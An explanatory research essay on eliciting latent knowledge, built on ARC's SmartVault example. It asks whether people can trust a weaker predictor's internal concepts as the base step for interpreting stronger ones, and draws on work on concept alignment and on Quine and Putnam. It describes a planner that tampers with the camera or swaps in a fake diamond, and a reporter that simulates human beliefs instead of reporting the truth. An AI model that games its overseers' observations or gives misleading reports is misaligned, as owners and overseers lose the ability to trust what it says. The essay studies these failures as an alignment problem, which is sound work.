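# Where human trust in a weaker AI predictor's concepts comes from

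## What does it mean to trust a weaker predictor's concepts?

A predictor is a machine-learning model that forecasts observations, such as what a camera will show after a particular action. To make a forecast, it computes many internal variables, some of which may represent things in the world, such as the position of an object or the state of a lock. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its forecasts are accurate, but nobody assigns meanings to the variables, so people have to work out afterwards what, if anything, a variable represents.

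Researchers call the effort to get at this hidden information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Some approaches start from a weaker predictor whose internal variables people already understand, then extend that understanding to stronger predictors, one at a time. For the starting point to be sound, someone must have grounds for believing that the weak predictor's variable for "the diamond is in the room" means that the diamond is in the room.

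### The SmartVault

The diamond comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A building called the SmartVault is full of sensors and actuators that can protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them instead. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera's observations and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast videos look good, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best predicted result.

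The search covers plans too complicated for anyone to follow, and the judges see only the video. So a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, scores as well as one that stops the robber. But the predictor's computation must reflect the tampering somewhere, because the tampering is why the camera will keep showing a diamond.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a reporter, a component that learns to answer questions in human terms, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", from the predictor's internal state. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases and rely on it to generalize to hard ones.

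To work out what such a reporter might learn, the report assumes that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and probabilities describe those dependencies. The predictor fixes the values of the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, computes a joint probability distribution over the other nodes, and uses it to predict the second part of the video. A person watching the video does something similar with different nodes, including one for the diamond's location.

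Two different reporters fit the training data. The direct translator answers using the information about the world in the predictor's own variables. If the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there, the direct translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the human variable to "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and answers with what a person would believe after seeing them.

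Let z be the predictor's internal state, v(z) the video it implies, and a the actions. Let T be the correct translation from the predictor's variables into human ones, and H(v, a) the conclusion a person draws from the video and actions. The direct translator outputs T(z) and the human simulator outputs H(v(z), a). When the people and the predictor both have the facts right, T(z) = H(v(z), a). If every training case is like that, both reporters make zero errors, so the data can't be used to choose between them. The reporters differ when tampering fools every observer, because T(z) is then "no" while H(v(z), a) is still "yes". If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower training error because it reproduces those mistakes.

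This argument is about what training could produce. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if there is one coherent story in which it produces the human simulator. The story doesn't establish how often gradient descent, the standard training procedure, would actually do so, which is an empirical question.

A person's or a model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. Ontology identification means finding which parts of a model's ontology correspond to which human concepts. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

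### A sequence of predictors

Early in 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and gave prizes to 32 of them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* credit one of the prize-winning strategies to Derek Shiller, to Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and to Oam Patel. Instead of confronting a powerful and unfamiliar predictor all at once, the trainers build a series of gradually more complex predictors M_1, M_2, ..., M_N, with a reporter for each, R_1, R_2, ..., R_N. They do not ask for R_N to be simple. They ask for the difference between each reporter and the next to be simple. One way to write the rule is to choose R_(k+1) so as to minimise

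L(R_(k+1)) + λ · C(R_(k+1) | R_k),

where L counts errors on questions that people can answer, C is the complexity of the change from R_k, and λ sets how heavily that complexity weighs.

The scheme is structured like a proof by induction. The base step is to establish a correct reporter for the first and weakest predictor, so R_1 must be a direct translator for M_1. The extension step carries a correct reporter from one predictor to the next. For the base step, the Alignment Research Center hopes that direct translation may be the simplest or fastest way to answer questions when the predictor is simple enough. For the extension step, it argues that turning a translator into a simulator always adds some fixed amount of complexity, so if the steps are small enough, updating the translator adds less. It also gives a counterexample in which a predictor adopts a second, unrelated way of predicting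 partway through the series.

The scheme depends on its base step more than the induction analogy suggests. Suppose R_1 is a human simulator. It reads only the video and the actions, and Christiano and colleagues observe that such a reporter keeps giving consistent answers when the predictor changes, as long as the videos are represented the same way. So the change from R_1 to R_2 incurs almost no penalty. The penalty was supposed to preserve a direct translator, but it preserves a human simulator even better, and nothing later in the series corrects the mistake. In *ELK Shard Theory*, Mini and Bousfield extend the proposal with a way to keep the reporters honest as they scale up, and they too start by training the reporter to be truthful.

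The 2021 report does not propose the sequence, though two of its footnotes discuss related ideas. The "weak AI" in its main text is a planner, which chooses the actuators' movements clumsily enough that people can see what happened. This makes the situations easy to label but leaves the predictor as strong and opaque as before. In one footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that engineers may have to train the predictor in stages on increasingly sophisticated plans, and they expect this to leave their argument unchanged. The other footnote considers a reporter that answers one narrow question. If people could trust that reporter, they could train a general reporter and require the two to agree. Trust would then extend from one question to others, while the predictor stayed the same.

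### Senses of "weaker"

The Alignment Research Center refers to "more powerful" predictors when it names the strategy, "more complex" ones when it describes the series, and "sufficiently simple" ones when it defends the base step. Power and complexity don't always go together. A predictor may be weaker because it is smaller, had less training data, is an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from partway through training), or forecasts less accurately than people do. None of these guarantees that its variables match human concepts.

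Size is the clearest case, and Christiano and colleagues work through it in an appendix on John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The game's imaginary inhabitants see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They explain changes in these counts with objects, such as a thing of size 4 that keeps still or a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor models the cells themselves. Its laws fit in a few lines, but it has no separate variable for any of the inhabitants' objects, so a direct translator must store the whole cell pattern that makes up each one. As the objects get larger, the translator grows in proportion to their cells, while the description of how the objects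 behave grows more slowly. At some size, simulating an inhabitant becomes simpler than translating directly.

That example is limited because its predictor forecasts very well and is weaker than people only in being simple to describe. A realistic predictor would also need a distribution over starting conditions, which the report acknowledges would be complex for a world with people in it. The appendix still shows that we can't infer that a predictor uses human concepts just because it has a short description.

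Less training data can cause a different kind of harm. Suppose M_1 learns only from footage of a vault where nobody ever interferes with the camera. In that footage, the diamond is on the pedestal whenever the screen shows it there, so a single variable, "diamond on screen", is enough for every prediction, and adding a variable for the diamond itself would not improve any of them. People who inspected M_1 would find that this variable agrees with "the diamond is in the room" on all the data, and they would wrongly give it that name.

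The one real attraction of an earlier checkpoint is that the later model grew out of it. The Alignment Research Center links the sequence proposal to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates. This view supports extending the early reporter to later models, but it assumes that somebody got the early reporter right.

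An error rate measures how often a model is wrong, not how it arrives at its answers. A predictor can be less accurate than people and still rely on correlations that no person would notice. In 2021, when large language models were far weaker than later ones, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the insides of these models contained some structures that people could recognise and many that they could not. Still, the report allows that the models may have worked mostly with human concepts that nobody had yet found. The observation is therefore stronger evidence against assuming that people understand a weak model's concepts than against assuming that those concepts are humanlike.

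Low accuracy also causes a problem that a strong predictor would mostly avoid. A direct translator reports the predictor's view of the world, including its errors. When M_1 is wrong about the diamond and the labellers are right, the labels count against the direct translator but not against a human simulator that has access to the true video. The 2021 report briefly mentions the same effect in a case where a human operator's trick also fools the predictor. This should happen more often with weaker predictors.

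### Three claims about one variable

Suppose people have picked out a variable u inside M_1 and labelled it "the diamond is in the room". To trust the label may mean any of these, from weakest to strongest:

1. On the cases people have checked, u correlates with the presence of the diamond.
2. M_1 uses u as the concept: its forecasts depend on u in the way that events in the world depend on the diamond's being there.
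3. The second claim also holds in situations that nobody has checked, including tampering that no observer could detect.

In a vault without tampering, "diamond on screen" satisfies the first claim perfectly, and so could a variable that has no influence on the forecasts. Under the second claim, if u stands for the diamond, switching it off should change the forecast for everything the diamond affects, such as the reading of a scale under the pedestal or what a visitor to the room will find. Switching off "diamond on screen" should change the forecast of the picture but not of the scale reading.

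Christiano and colleagues include a similar pair of conditions among their informal signs that a model knows a fact. Some feature of the model's computation should be robustly correlated with the fact, and that correlation should be causally responsible for the model's good performance. They consider it strong evidence of knowledge when all their signs are present, but they do not call the signs a definition, and they say they do not know how to test for them in an arbitrary case.

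The third claim concerns the meaning of u, not its accuracy. A robber may fool M_1 itself, so that u indicates a diamond after the diamond has gone. The value of u is then false, but u can still mean what its label says. What counts against the claim is a case where M_1's forecasts take account of the theft and u still indicates a diamond. The direct translator and the human simulator agree wherever people can check, so establishing only the first claim in the base step does not distinguish them. If M_1 is too weak to represent any theft that people couldn't detect, the two reporters may agree on everything M_1 can forecast and differ only in how they reach their answers. That difference starts to matter when the extension step reaches a stronger predictor.

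*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the ELK report, formalises the demand for the third claim as two guarantees. People supply error-free answers on an "easy set" of cases. An automated method must then find a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no, and that answers yes for at least one case outside the easy set. The first guarantee rules out random answers, and the second rules out a reporter that memorises the labelled cases and never answers yes to any others. Banning even one false yes is strict, and the paper suggests that a much looser safety guarantee might support its argument equally well.

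For the SmartVault, the third claim requires the match to extend beyond the checked cases to hidden ones, but not to strange ones. The discussion attached to *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives a strange case, in which robotic surgery turns a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog passes every ordinary test of health and then starves, because its mirrored biochemistry cannot use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond, though, is still a diamond for every purpose its owner has. Checked examples of "healthy" would not have revealed which changes matter. One reply in the same discussion is that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases and the planner could steer towards outcomes where the answer is clear. Christiano and colleagues similarly restrict their problem to questions with an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what had happened, such as whether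 a robber carried off the diamond.

### Meaning and deception

Trusting that a variable means "the diamond is in the room" is different from trusting that a model is not deceiving anyone. A human simulator gives false answers without any plan to mislead, because it computes what a person would believe, a function that fit the training data. Christiano and colleagues choose questions about plain physical facts partly to avoid settling what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". People might also read the diamond variable correctly inside a system whose planner is searching for ways to fool the camera, and they would discover the deception through that correct reading.

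The 2021 report treats learned optimization, in which a model carries out goal-directed searches of its own, as a second difficulty and mostly sets it aside. It expresses doubt that this problem can be sharply distinguished from ontology identification, and leaves open whether ontology identification makes up 5% or 50% of what remains to be solved. The two problems are probably easier to separate when the first predictor is weak, since such a model may be unable to plan any deception. But a model that is incapable of deceit can still have a variable for "diamond on screen" that everyone mistakes for a variable representing the diamond itself.

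## When does an internal variable mean what its label says?

A label such as "the diamond is in the room" plays no part in a predictor's computation. Deleting it, or swapping it with another variable's label, would not change any forecast. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about suggestive names when they still wrote their programs' variables by hand. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may come to believe that the program understands something. McDermott advised naming the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that the program understood anything. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes this advice by way of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

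*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same paper, describes another of his examples. A program of the period might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), a link between two symbols. If a programmer renames the second symbol G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but the link no longer looks like knowledge about happiness.

Giving a variable a random name removes a bad reason for thinking that it has a certain meaning, but doesn't show that it lacks that meaning. A good weather simulation would become unreadable if all its variables had random names, but its forecasts would still be right. A good reason for assigning a variable a meaning has to come from how it relates to the inputs, the other variables and the outputs. The variables of a trained network start out with only index numbers, as McDermott recommended, but once somebody looks at a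 few examples and writes down a name, people are again tempted to treat the name as evidence of meaning.

### Four standards

People might make three claims about a variable u labelled "the diamond is in the room": that it correlates with the diamond's presence, that the predictor uses it as the concept, and that both of these hold in unchecked situations. These claims contain four standards, because the second combines two, and a variable can meet one of them without meeting the other.

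One step above correlation is a causal role, meaning that the predictor computes its forecasts from u and would forecast worse without it. "Diamond on screen" has such a role, because forecasts of the picture really do depend on it. What it lacks is the next standard, the right response to interventions: forcing it to 0 does not change the forecast in all the ways that taking the diamond out of the room would. (Forcing a variable to a value inside a trained network raises technical problems of its own.)

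The strongest standard, stability under changed conditions, can fail even when u meets all the others. Suppose u tracks whether something with the diamond's weight and sparkle is on the pedestal. In a vault that has never contained a fake, u responds correctly to every intervention anyone tries. If a thief then swaps in a good replica, u stays at 1, even if the predictor uses another variable to forecast correctly that a jeweller will reject the stone.

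This ordering is reliable only for a predictor that is usually right. A poor predictor could use u exactly as one would use a belief about the diamond and still be wrong in 30% of cases. Its u would respond well to interventions but correlate badly with the diamond's presence. Anyone who screens a weak predictor's variables by correlation could throw out the one with the intended meaning and keep a more accurate one that means something else.

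### Two maps between models of the world

These standards apply to one variable at a time. Defining a correct translation of all a person's concepts requires a map between two whole models of the world, the person's and the AI's. Let S be the set of histories the person can conceive of, P the person's prior probability distribution over them, and O the function that gives the observations each history would produce, such as a video. The AI's model has its own histories S′, prior P′ and observation function O′. Both models produce the same kind of observations.

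The intended correspondence is a function c from S′ to S that takes each of the AI's histories to the human history that describes the same events. To answer a question, the AI works out which s′ is likely, applies c, and reads the answer off the result. The direct translator that Christiano and colleagues describe takes this route. Their human simulator uses a rival map that passes through observations:

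c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

To compute c\*, one generates the video that s′ implies and asks what a person would infer from it. The result is a probability distribution over human histories, since many histories could produce the same video.

In Christiano and colleagues' example, where the predictor has a node for each position (x, y, z), c is the search through those nodes for the diamond. Take two histories in the predictor's model, REAL′ and FAKE′:

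| What the predictor's nodes record | Diamond's location under c | What the camera shows | Diamond's location under c\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAL′: diamond at the pedestal, nothing in front of the lens | Inside the SmartVault | Diamond on the pedestal | Almost certainly inside the SmartVault |
| FAKE′: diamond at a position inside the pack, photograph in front of the lens | Inside a robber's pack | Diamond on the pedestal | Almost certainly inside the SmartVault |

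If the vault measures 10 by 10 by 3 metres and the predictor divides it into one-centimetre cubes, the vault alone has 300 million nodes. No single node means "the diamond is in the room". That label describes a function of all of them, so a search for one variable that fits it would fail even though the predictor has all the information.

The function is also more complicated than a loop over positions. A robber's pack moves, so c must first locate the pack from the same nodes. If the robber leaves a different real diamond on the pedestal, the nodes at that moment look the same as they did before the theft, so c can detect that the original is gone only by tracking it from one moment to the next. If the nodes recorded atoms instead of objects, c would also have to specify which arrangements of carbon count as a diamond.

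The map c therefore discards information. Suppose the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't. Then c drops every fact about which bacteria live where, and their effects look like random bad luck to the person. But c may be complicated, whereas given the AI's model, specifying c\* requires only the person's prior and observation function. So c\* may be simpler to learn, just as simulating an inhabitant of the Game of Life becomes simpler than translating once the objects are large enough.

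### When the predictor has the poorer model

The function c: S′ → S maps each of the AI's histories to a single human history, so it exists only if each AI history determines every fact in the human history. This is a reasonable assumption for a superhuman predictor, which is the case Christiano and colleagues mainly have in mind, but a poor one for a weak predictor.

For example, the predictor that learned only from undisturbed footage has just the variable "diamond on screen". A single history in its model, in which the picture shows a diamond throughout, matches both a human history where the diamond is safe and one where a photograph covers the lens, so no function from S′ to S can return the right answer in both cases. Similarly, jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A mineralogist can ask whether the jadeite is still in the vault, but a predictor with one variable for jade can't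 answer the question.

People could settle for a probability distribution over the human histories that fit s′. But the predictor doesn't assign probabilities to these histories, so the probabilities would have to come from people's own prior. For the footage predictor, that procedure is the formula for c\*. So when a weak predictor lacks a concept, the best available translation of its state gives people back their own beliefs. This is an inference from the form of the two maps. It is a problem for any plan that begins with a weak predictor, because the plan depends on the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator, and that difference disappears for exactly the concepts the predictor lacks.

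Work on honesty runs into the same gap. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model M^A and the real structure of its environment as another causal model, M\*. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the most probable value of Y according to M^A, given what the agent observes:

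Pr_{M^A}(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_{M^A}(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ.

This definition applies only if Y is a variable in M^A. Friedl and colleagues therefore assume that M^A and M\* have the same variables. They list this assumption among their limitations and ask what an honest answer would be when a variable "does not map to anything in your world model". They raise the question about advanced agents with unfamiliar concepts, but it matters just as much for simple agents. Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. A capable system can infer from these measurements whether the sun was shining. A system that only extrapolates the measurements may have no variable for sunshine, in which case there is no fact about what it believes about sunshine.

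Richens and Everitt proved, as Friedl and colleagues report, that an agent must have learned the true causal dynamics of its environment if it is "robustly capable", which means that it chooses an optimal policy under every shift in the environment. A weak predictor is by definition not robustly capable, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a diamond variable inside it. It more likely has a cruder variable, which would be accurately labeled "bright object in the middle of the picture".

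### A formal definition of matching concepts

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give a precise account of when a machine's concepts match a person's. They call this match "alignment", a relation between two vocabularies that has nothing to do with an AI's goals. Factors in the world G_1, ..., G_n, such as an object's colour and shape, together cause an input X, such as an image. A model computes variables M_1, ..., M_k from X. In the simplest version, people understand some of the factors directly, and changing one factor doesn't change the others.

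The idea behind the definition is a game in which a person has a knob for each of the factors they understand and a display of the model's variables. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the display. If they can work out which variable goes with which knob, they can give the variable the knob's name. For this to work, each variable M_j that people want to interpret must have the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j),

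where π(j) picks out one factor that people understand and N_j is independent noise. There are two conditions:

- **D1.** As long as someone holds G_π(j) fixed, M_j stays the same, whatever anyone does to the other factors. Every factor that people understand must also have at least one variable.
- **D2.** When G_π(j) increases, the average value of M_j always moves in the same direction, either up or down.

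Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, a property researchers had often taken as a sign of interpretability. D2 is an extra requirement. Without it, a variable could depend on size alone but take the value 7 for small objects, 2 for medium ones and 9 for large ones, and nobody changing an object's size would recognise what the variable represented. The definition allows several variables to track the same factor, because people can trace each variable back to that factor.

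Marconato and colleagues argue that agreement with human annotations, the usual measure of the quality of learned concepts, isn't enough. In one of their examples, engineers train a model to encode the shape and size of a white figure on a black background, with complete annotations for both. The figure is always in the centre during training. The engineers then freeze the model and move the figure around. A classifier has to tell whether the figure is closer to the top right or the bottom left corner, using only the model's shape and size variables. These should contain no information about position, yet a classifier can do better than chance. Information about position has leaked into the variables labelled "shape" and "size", and comparing them with the annotations during training would not have revealed it.

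D1 correctly rejects "diamond on screen" as a variable for "the diamond is in the room", because covering the lens with a photograph of an empty pedestal changes the variable while the diamond stays where it is. But D1 and D2 together also reject variables that do mean what their labels say. Suppose a forgery is so good that the predictor's input is identical to what it would be with the diamond present. The variable is computed from that input, so it has the same value in both situations. D1 requires that with the diamond gone, the forgery makes no difference to the variable. The variable therefore has the same value whether the diamond is present or absent, which violates D2. So no variable can satisfy both D1 and D2 if people can make perfect forgeries. Under this definition, a variable cannot mean "the diamond is in the room" and be wrong, which matters for weak predictors because they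 are wrong more often.

Marconato and colleagues also apply the definition to the relation between the model's variables and a person's concepts, H, which the person forms from the same input. They point out that H can differ greatly from the factors in the world. Most people can see that an apple is red but know nothing about the biological processes that made it ripe. H is the right target for explaining a model's decisions to somebody, but it's a dangerous target in the vault. A variable that reproduces whatever a person would conclude from the video perfectly matches the person's concept "the diamond is in the room", so it meets both conditions even though it is exactly what a human simulator computes.

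### Many interpretations make the same answers true

No matter how many answers the teacher gives, many interpretations of the same network fit them.

Part of this difficulty is ordinary lack of data. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 possible states and people have labelled 980 of them "diamond" or "no diamond". There are 2^20 ways to label the remaining 20, so over a million interpretations agree with every label. Requiring the concept to be a direction in activation space, where each coordinate is one neuron's activity, still leaves many possibilities. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 labelled examples, the directions that score every example exactly right typically form a family with 3,096 dimensions.

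More labels reduce this freedom, but two philosophers argued that some would remain even if people had all possible data. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only by using an expression they have already translated as "the same". If they translate it instead as "part of the same animal as", "gavagai" can still mean "undetached part of a rabbit". Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them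 correct.

Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion from mathematical logic in "Models and Reality" (1980). An interpretation of a theory assigns objects to its names and sets of objects to its predicates. Logicians call the interpretation a model if it makes every sentence of the theory true. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem shows that if a theory in a standard logical language has an infinite model, it also has models of other sizes. So even an ideal theory, one that agreed with every observation anyone could make, would have many models, and its truth could not determine what its words refer to.

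The simplest version of the argument, which Putnam set out in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), works by changing what words refer to. If we swap the diamond and the replica throughout, "the diamond" refers to the replica, and "is in the room" applies to the replica exactly when the diamond is in the room. The sentence "the diamond is in the room" is still true in exactly the same situations as before.

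A shuffle of that kind is harmless to the vault's owner, who wants an answer that is "yes" in exactly the right situations. The shuffled interpretation gives that answer, and so does one that refers to undetached parts of diamonds. The owner could lose the diamond under an interpretation such as "diamond on screen", which agrees with the intended one on the labelled cases but disagrees on others.

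Putnam's argument is more damaging to one possible way of ruling out human simulators, which is to require that a reporter always translate the predictor's state through a dictionary linking human words to parts of the network. A reporter could meet this requirement by first working out what the teacher would say and then constructing a dictionary under which the predictor's state makes it true. It would still be telling people what they already believe. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic has a model, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. So if the teacher's answers come out true under some interpretation, that is very weak evidence that the interpretation is the intended one.

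David Lewis answered Putnam in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984). Putnam had anticipated the reply that causal connections fix what words refer to. He objected that this reply only adds another sentence to the theory, and that "cause" can be reinterpreted like any other word. Lewis thought this objection was mistaken. If reference depends on a constraint, an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not just make the sentence describing it true.

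His own constraint was that some properties are more eligible than others to be a word's meaning, because they mark real similarities between things. Green is more eligible than "green if someone examines it before 2030, and otherwise blue". The correct interpretation is then the one that best balances making people's sentences true with assigning eligible meanings to their words.

A training objective that penalises complicated reporters roughly imitates this balance, but complexity depends on the terms of the description. In terms of the network's own variables, "diamond on screen" may be a single node, while "the diamond is in the room" may require a search through 300 million nodes. In terms of physics, the ranking plausibly reverses, because diamonds share a crystal structure, whereas the things that look like diamonds to one particular camera include glass and photographs. The simplicity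 that engineers can measure in the network matches eligibility in the world, which is what Lewis meant, only if the network has learned the world's natural categories. Whether it has is an empirical question.

### How far causal structure helps

A trained predictor is in one respect easier to interpret than Quine's unknown language, because people already know that its inputs are videos and actions and its outputs are pictures. If someone attaches the label "diamond" to a variable that tracks eggs, forcing the variable to 0 removes eggs from the forecast pictures, and nobody can defend the label by reinterpreting the pictures. Since the meanings of the inputs and outputs are fixed, a wrong label can go undetected only if it preserves all the causal relations between them. Someone could swap the labels of two identical locks on the same door without anyone noticing, but it is hard to find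 anything that could replace the diamond as perfectly in a predictor that forecasts many of its effects.

We can use the same idea to test a whole map. Let t be a change that people can describe, such as removing whatever is in front of the lens. Let f′(t, s′) be the result of that change in the AI's model and f(t, s) its result in the human model. A correct translation should satisfy

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

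Making the change and translating should give the same result in either order. The indirect map c\* fails this test on FAKE′. If we remove the photograph first, the camera shows an empty pedestal and c\* gives "no diamond". If we translate first, c\* gives a vault with the diamond inside and a clear lens, so there is no photograph to remove and the diamond stays where it was.

To run the test, though, someone has to know which change to the predictor's internal state corresponds to removing the photograph. That already requires a partial translation, and if people get it by comparing videos, they are relying on c\* again. They could instead remove the photograph in a real vault and show the predictor the new footage, but this tests only the forms of tampering they can think of and carry out.

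The mathematician Max Newman identified a deeper limit in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough objects can have any structure if one can choose the relations freely. The same holds for a network if the reporter can combine its activations in any way. For any reversible function g that scrambles the states, the scrambled dynamics g ∘ f′ ∘ g⁻¹ have the same structure as the original dynamics f′. Causal structure therefore constrains meaning only after people have restricted the candidates to variables that the network actually computes, or to simple functions of them, which again raises Lewis's question of which candidates are eligible.

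The history of a variable may provide further evidence. The name "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave it to that planet in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Engineers can save checkpoints of a network during training and see which training data made a variable appear. That history can show that u is about the vault and not about eggs, but it can't show whether u represents the diamond or the picture of it if the two always occurred together in the training data.

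How much causal structure a weaker predictor has depends on what it has had to forecast. In a predictor that forecasts only undisturbed footage, "diamond in the room" and "diamond on screen" would have the same causes and effects, so no internal test could favour one label over the other. If engineers trained an equally small predictor to forecast scale readings and visitors' reports as well, in a vault where people sometimes cover the camera, the two concepts would have different effects, and a predictor that treated them as one would make measurable errors. People who want a weak predictor with a diamond variable would do better to vary what it must predict than to make it smaller.

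## Is trusting the weaker predictor the same unsolved problem again?

Suppose engineers take that course and train a small predictor on scale readings and visitors' reports as well as footage. It probably has something inside it that stands for the diamond, but somebody still has to find it, and that looks a lot like the task the sequence of predictors should have made unnecessary. The charge of circularity can be put like this:

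1. The weaker predictor is itself a product of training, and nobody assigned meanings to its variables.
2. To answer questions in human terms from those variables, people need a correspondence between the predictor's ontology and their own.
3. People can check a proposed correspondence only by their own judgement, whether they are judging single answers or an account of how the predictor works.
4. Ontology identification is hard because a wrong correspondence, such as the human simulator's, can satisfy that judgement as well as the right one does.
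5. So the base step is an instance of the problem that the whole scheme set out to avoid.

The conclusion follows, but it doesn't make the scheme circular, because people don't have to trust a reporter for the strong predictor before they can trust one for the weak predictor. A proof by induction also begins with an instance of what it has to prove, and that instance can be easy. The scheme depends on whether its first instance is easy.

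Christiano and colleagues ran into a similar circular problem with a strong predictor. If labels reflect only what people understand, one remedy is to improve people's understanding until it matches the predictor's. They consider a speculative method called imitative generalization, which searches for the change to a person's model of the world that would let the person, with AI assistants, make the best forecasts. Ideally, the change adds something like an account of transistors and leaves the concepts "diamond" and "robber" alone. In the worst case, the best model contains neither concept, so the person can forecast very well with it but doesn't know how to use it to answer questions about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues describe this as being "back to square one". People with a weak predictor are in the same position, except that the model they have is smaller.

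Engineers can train a weak predictor in a vault simple enough for people to label almost without error. But the direct translator and the human simulator fit correct labels equally well, so something other than the labels has to favour the translator.

### The case that the first instance is easier

The Alignment Research Center suggests that a human simulator and a direct translator differ in complexity or computation time. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including how all the concepts affect one another, and a way of drawing inferences from it. A direct translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor. Engineers can therefore make the translator simpler or faster by using a smaller predictor, as small as they like, without changing the simulator's complexity or computation time, which depends on people.

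Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to specify and a direct translator takes 40,000 bits plus 20 bits for every variable in the predictor.

| Variables in the predictor | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Cheaper reporter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| 10,000 | 240,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
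| 48,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 200,000 | 4,040,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |

If both reporters fit the labels perfectly and training penalises complexity, training should select the simpler one. The translator is simpler below 48,000 variables, but beyond that the simulator is simpler by a growing margin. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on the translator's complexity. They imagine a predictor that works with low-level physics and a reporter that must output the number of people in a room. Each layer between the two descriptions (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields) could make the translation longer. They add that the example isn't realistic and that the physical world has only so many layers.

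A weak predictor may have a second advantage. A strong predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains a model of people, and a reporter could reuse that model to simulate them with little extra computation. If the predictor has only ever forecast an empty vault, it has no such model, and a reporter that simulates people has to do all of that computation itself. Christiano and colleagues discuss this kind of reuse but don't give it much weight, because a reporter that can't reuse a model of people can still learn one.

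Speed is a separate argument from simplicity. To answer a question, a human simulator has to run an inference through a person's whole model, while a translator may be able to look the answer up by reusing inference the predictor has already done. If the inference is hard enough, this could favour the translator however large the predictor gets, and Christiano and colleagues found this idea more hopeful than penalising complexity. The argument fails if the training cases are easy to think through, because the simulator's running time is then roughly constant too, and translating a large enough predictor again takes more computation. Cases that defeat both reporters, such as working out what an encrypted message says, give neither an advantage. The cases people can label with confidence are mostly ones they can think through quickly, so the labels for a base step are likely to come from the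 situations where speed separates the reporters least.

### Which side of the crossing is a model on?

The crossing point depends heavily on the guesses. If the simulator takes 100,000 bits instead of 1,000,000, the crossing point falls to 3,000 variables. If each variable adds 200 bits to the translator instead of 20, it falls to 4,800. With both changes, it falls to 300. For a predictor with 10,000 variables, the translator takes far fewer bits than the simulator under the original guesses, but more under all three alternatives.

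Engineers could estimate the simulator's size by training a reporter that receives only the video and the actions, and so has nothing to translate, then shrinking it until it begins to make errors. This gives an upper limit, since somebody might find a smaller one. The translator's size is much harder to estimate. The only sure way to show that a translator fits into 240,000 bits is to produce one and establish that it is a translator, and anyone who could do that would have finished the base step. The charge of circularity therefore has real force, because the argument that the first instance is easy depends on a quantity that people can measure only after solving that instance.

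An indirect test would be to give a second reporter the predictor's internal variables and see whether it needs far fewer bits. If it does, the variables are useful, but the reporter still may not be translating them as intended. The predictor has to forecast the picture, so it may well have a variable for "diamond on screen", and reading that variable takes fewer bits than finding a diamond among the pixels.

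This possibility also shows that the comparison in bits may use the wrong alternative to the direct translator. A model can fit the labels without being a full human simulator. If every labelled case is easy, the rule "yes if the screen shows a diamond" fits them all and might take 500 bits, far fewer than any direct translator in the table. Trainers can rule it out by including cases in which the picture is misleading and the labellers know it, but a short rule can still fit the labels without accounting for the kinds of trick they leave out.

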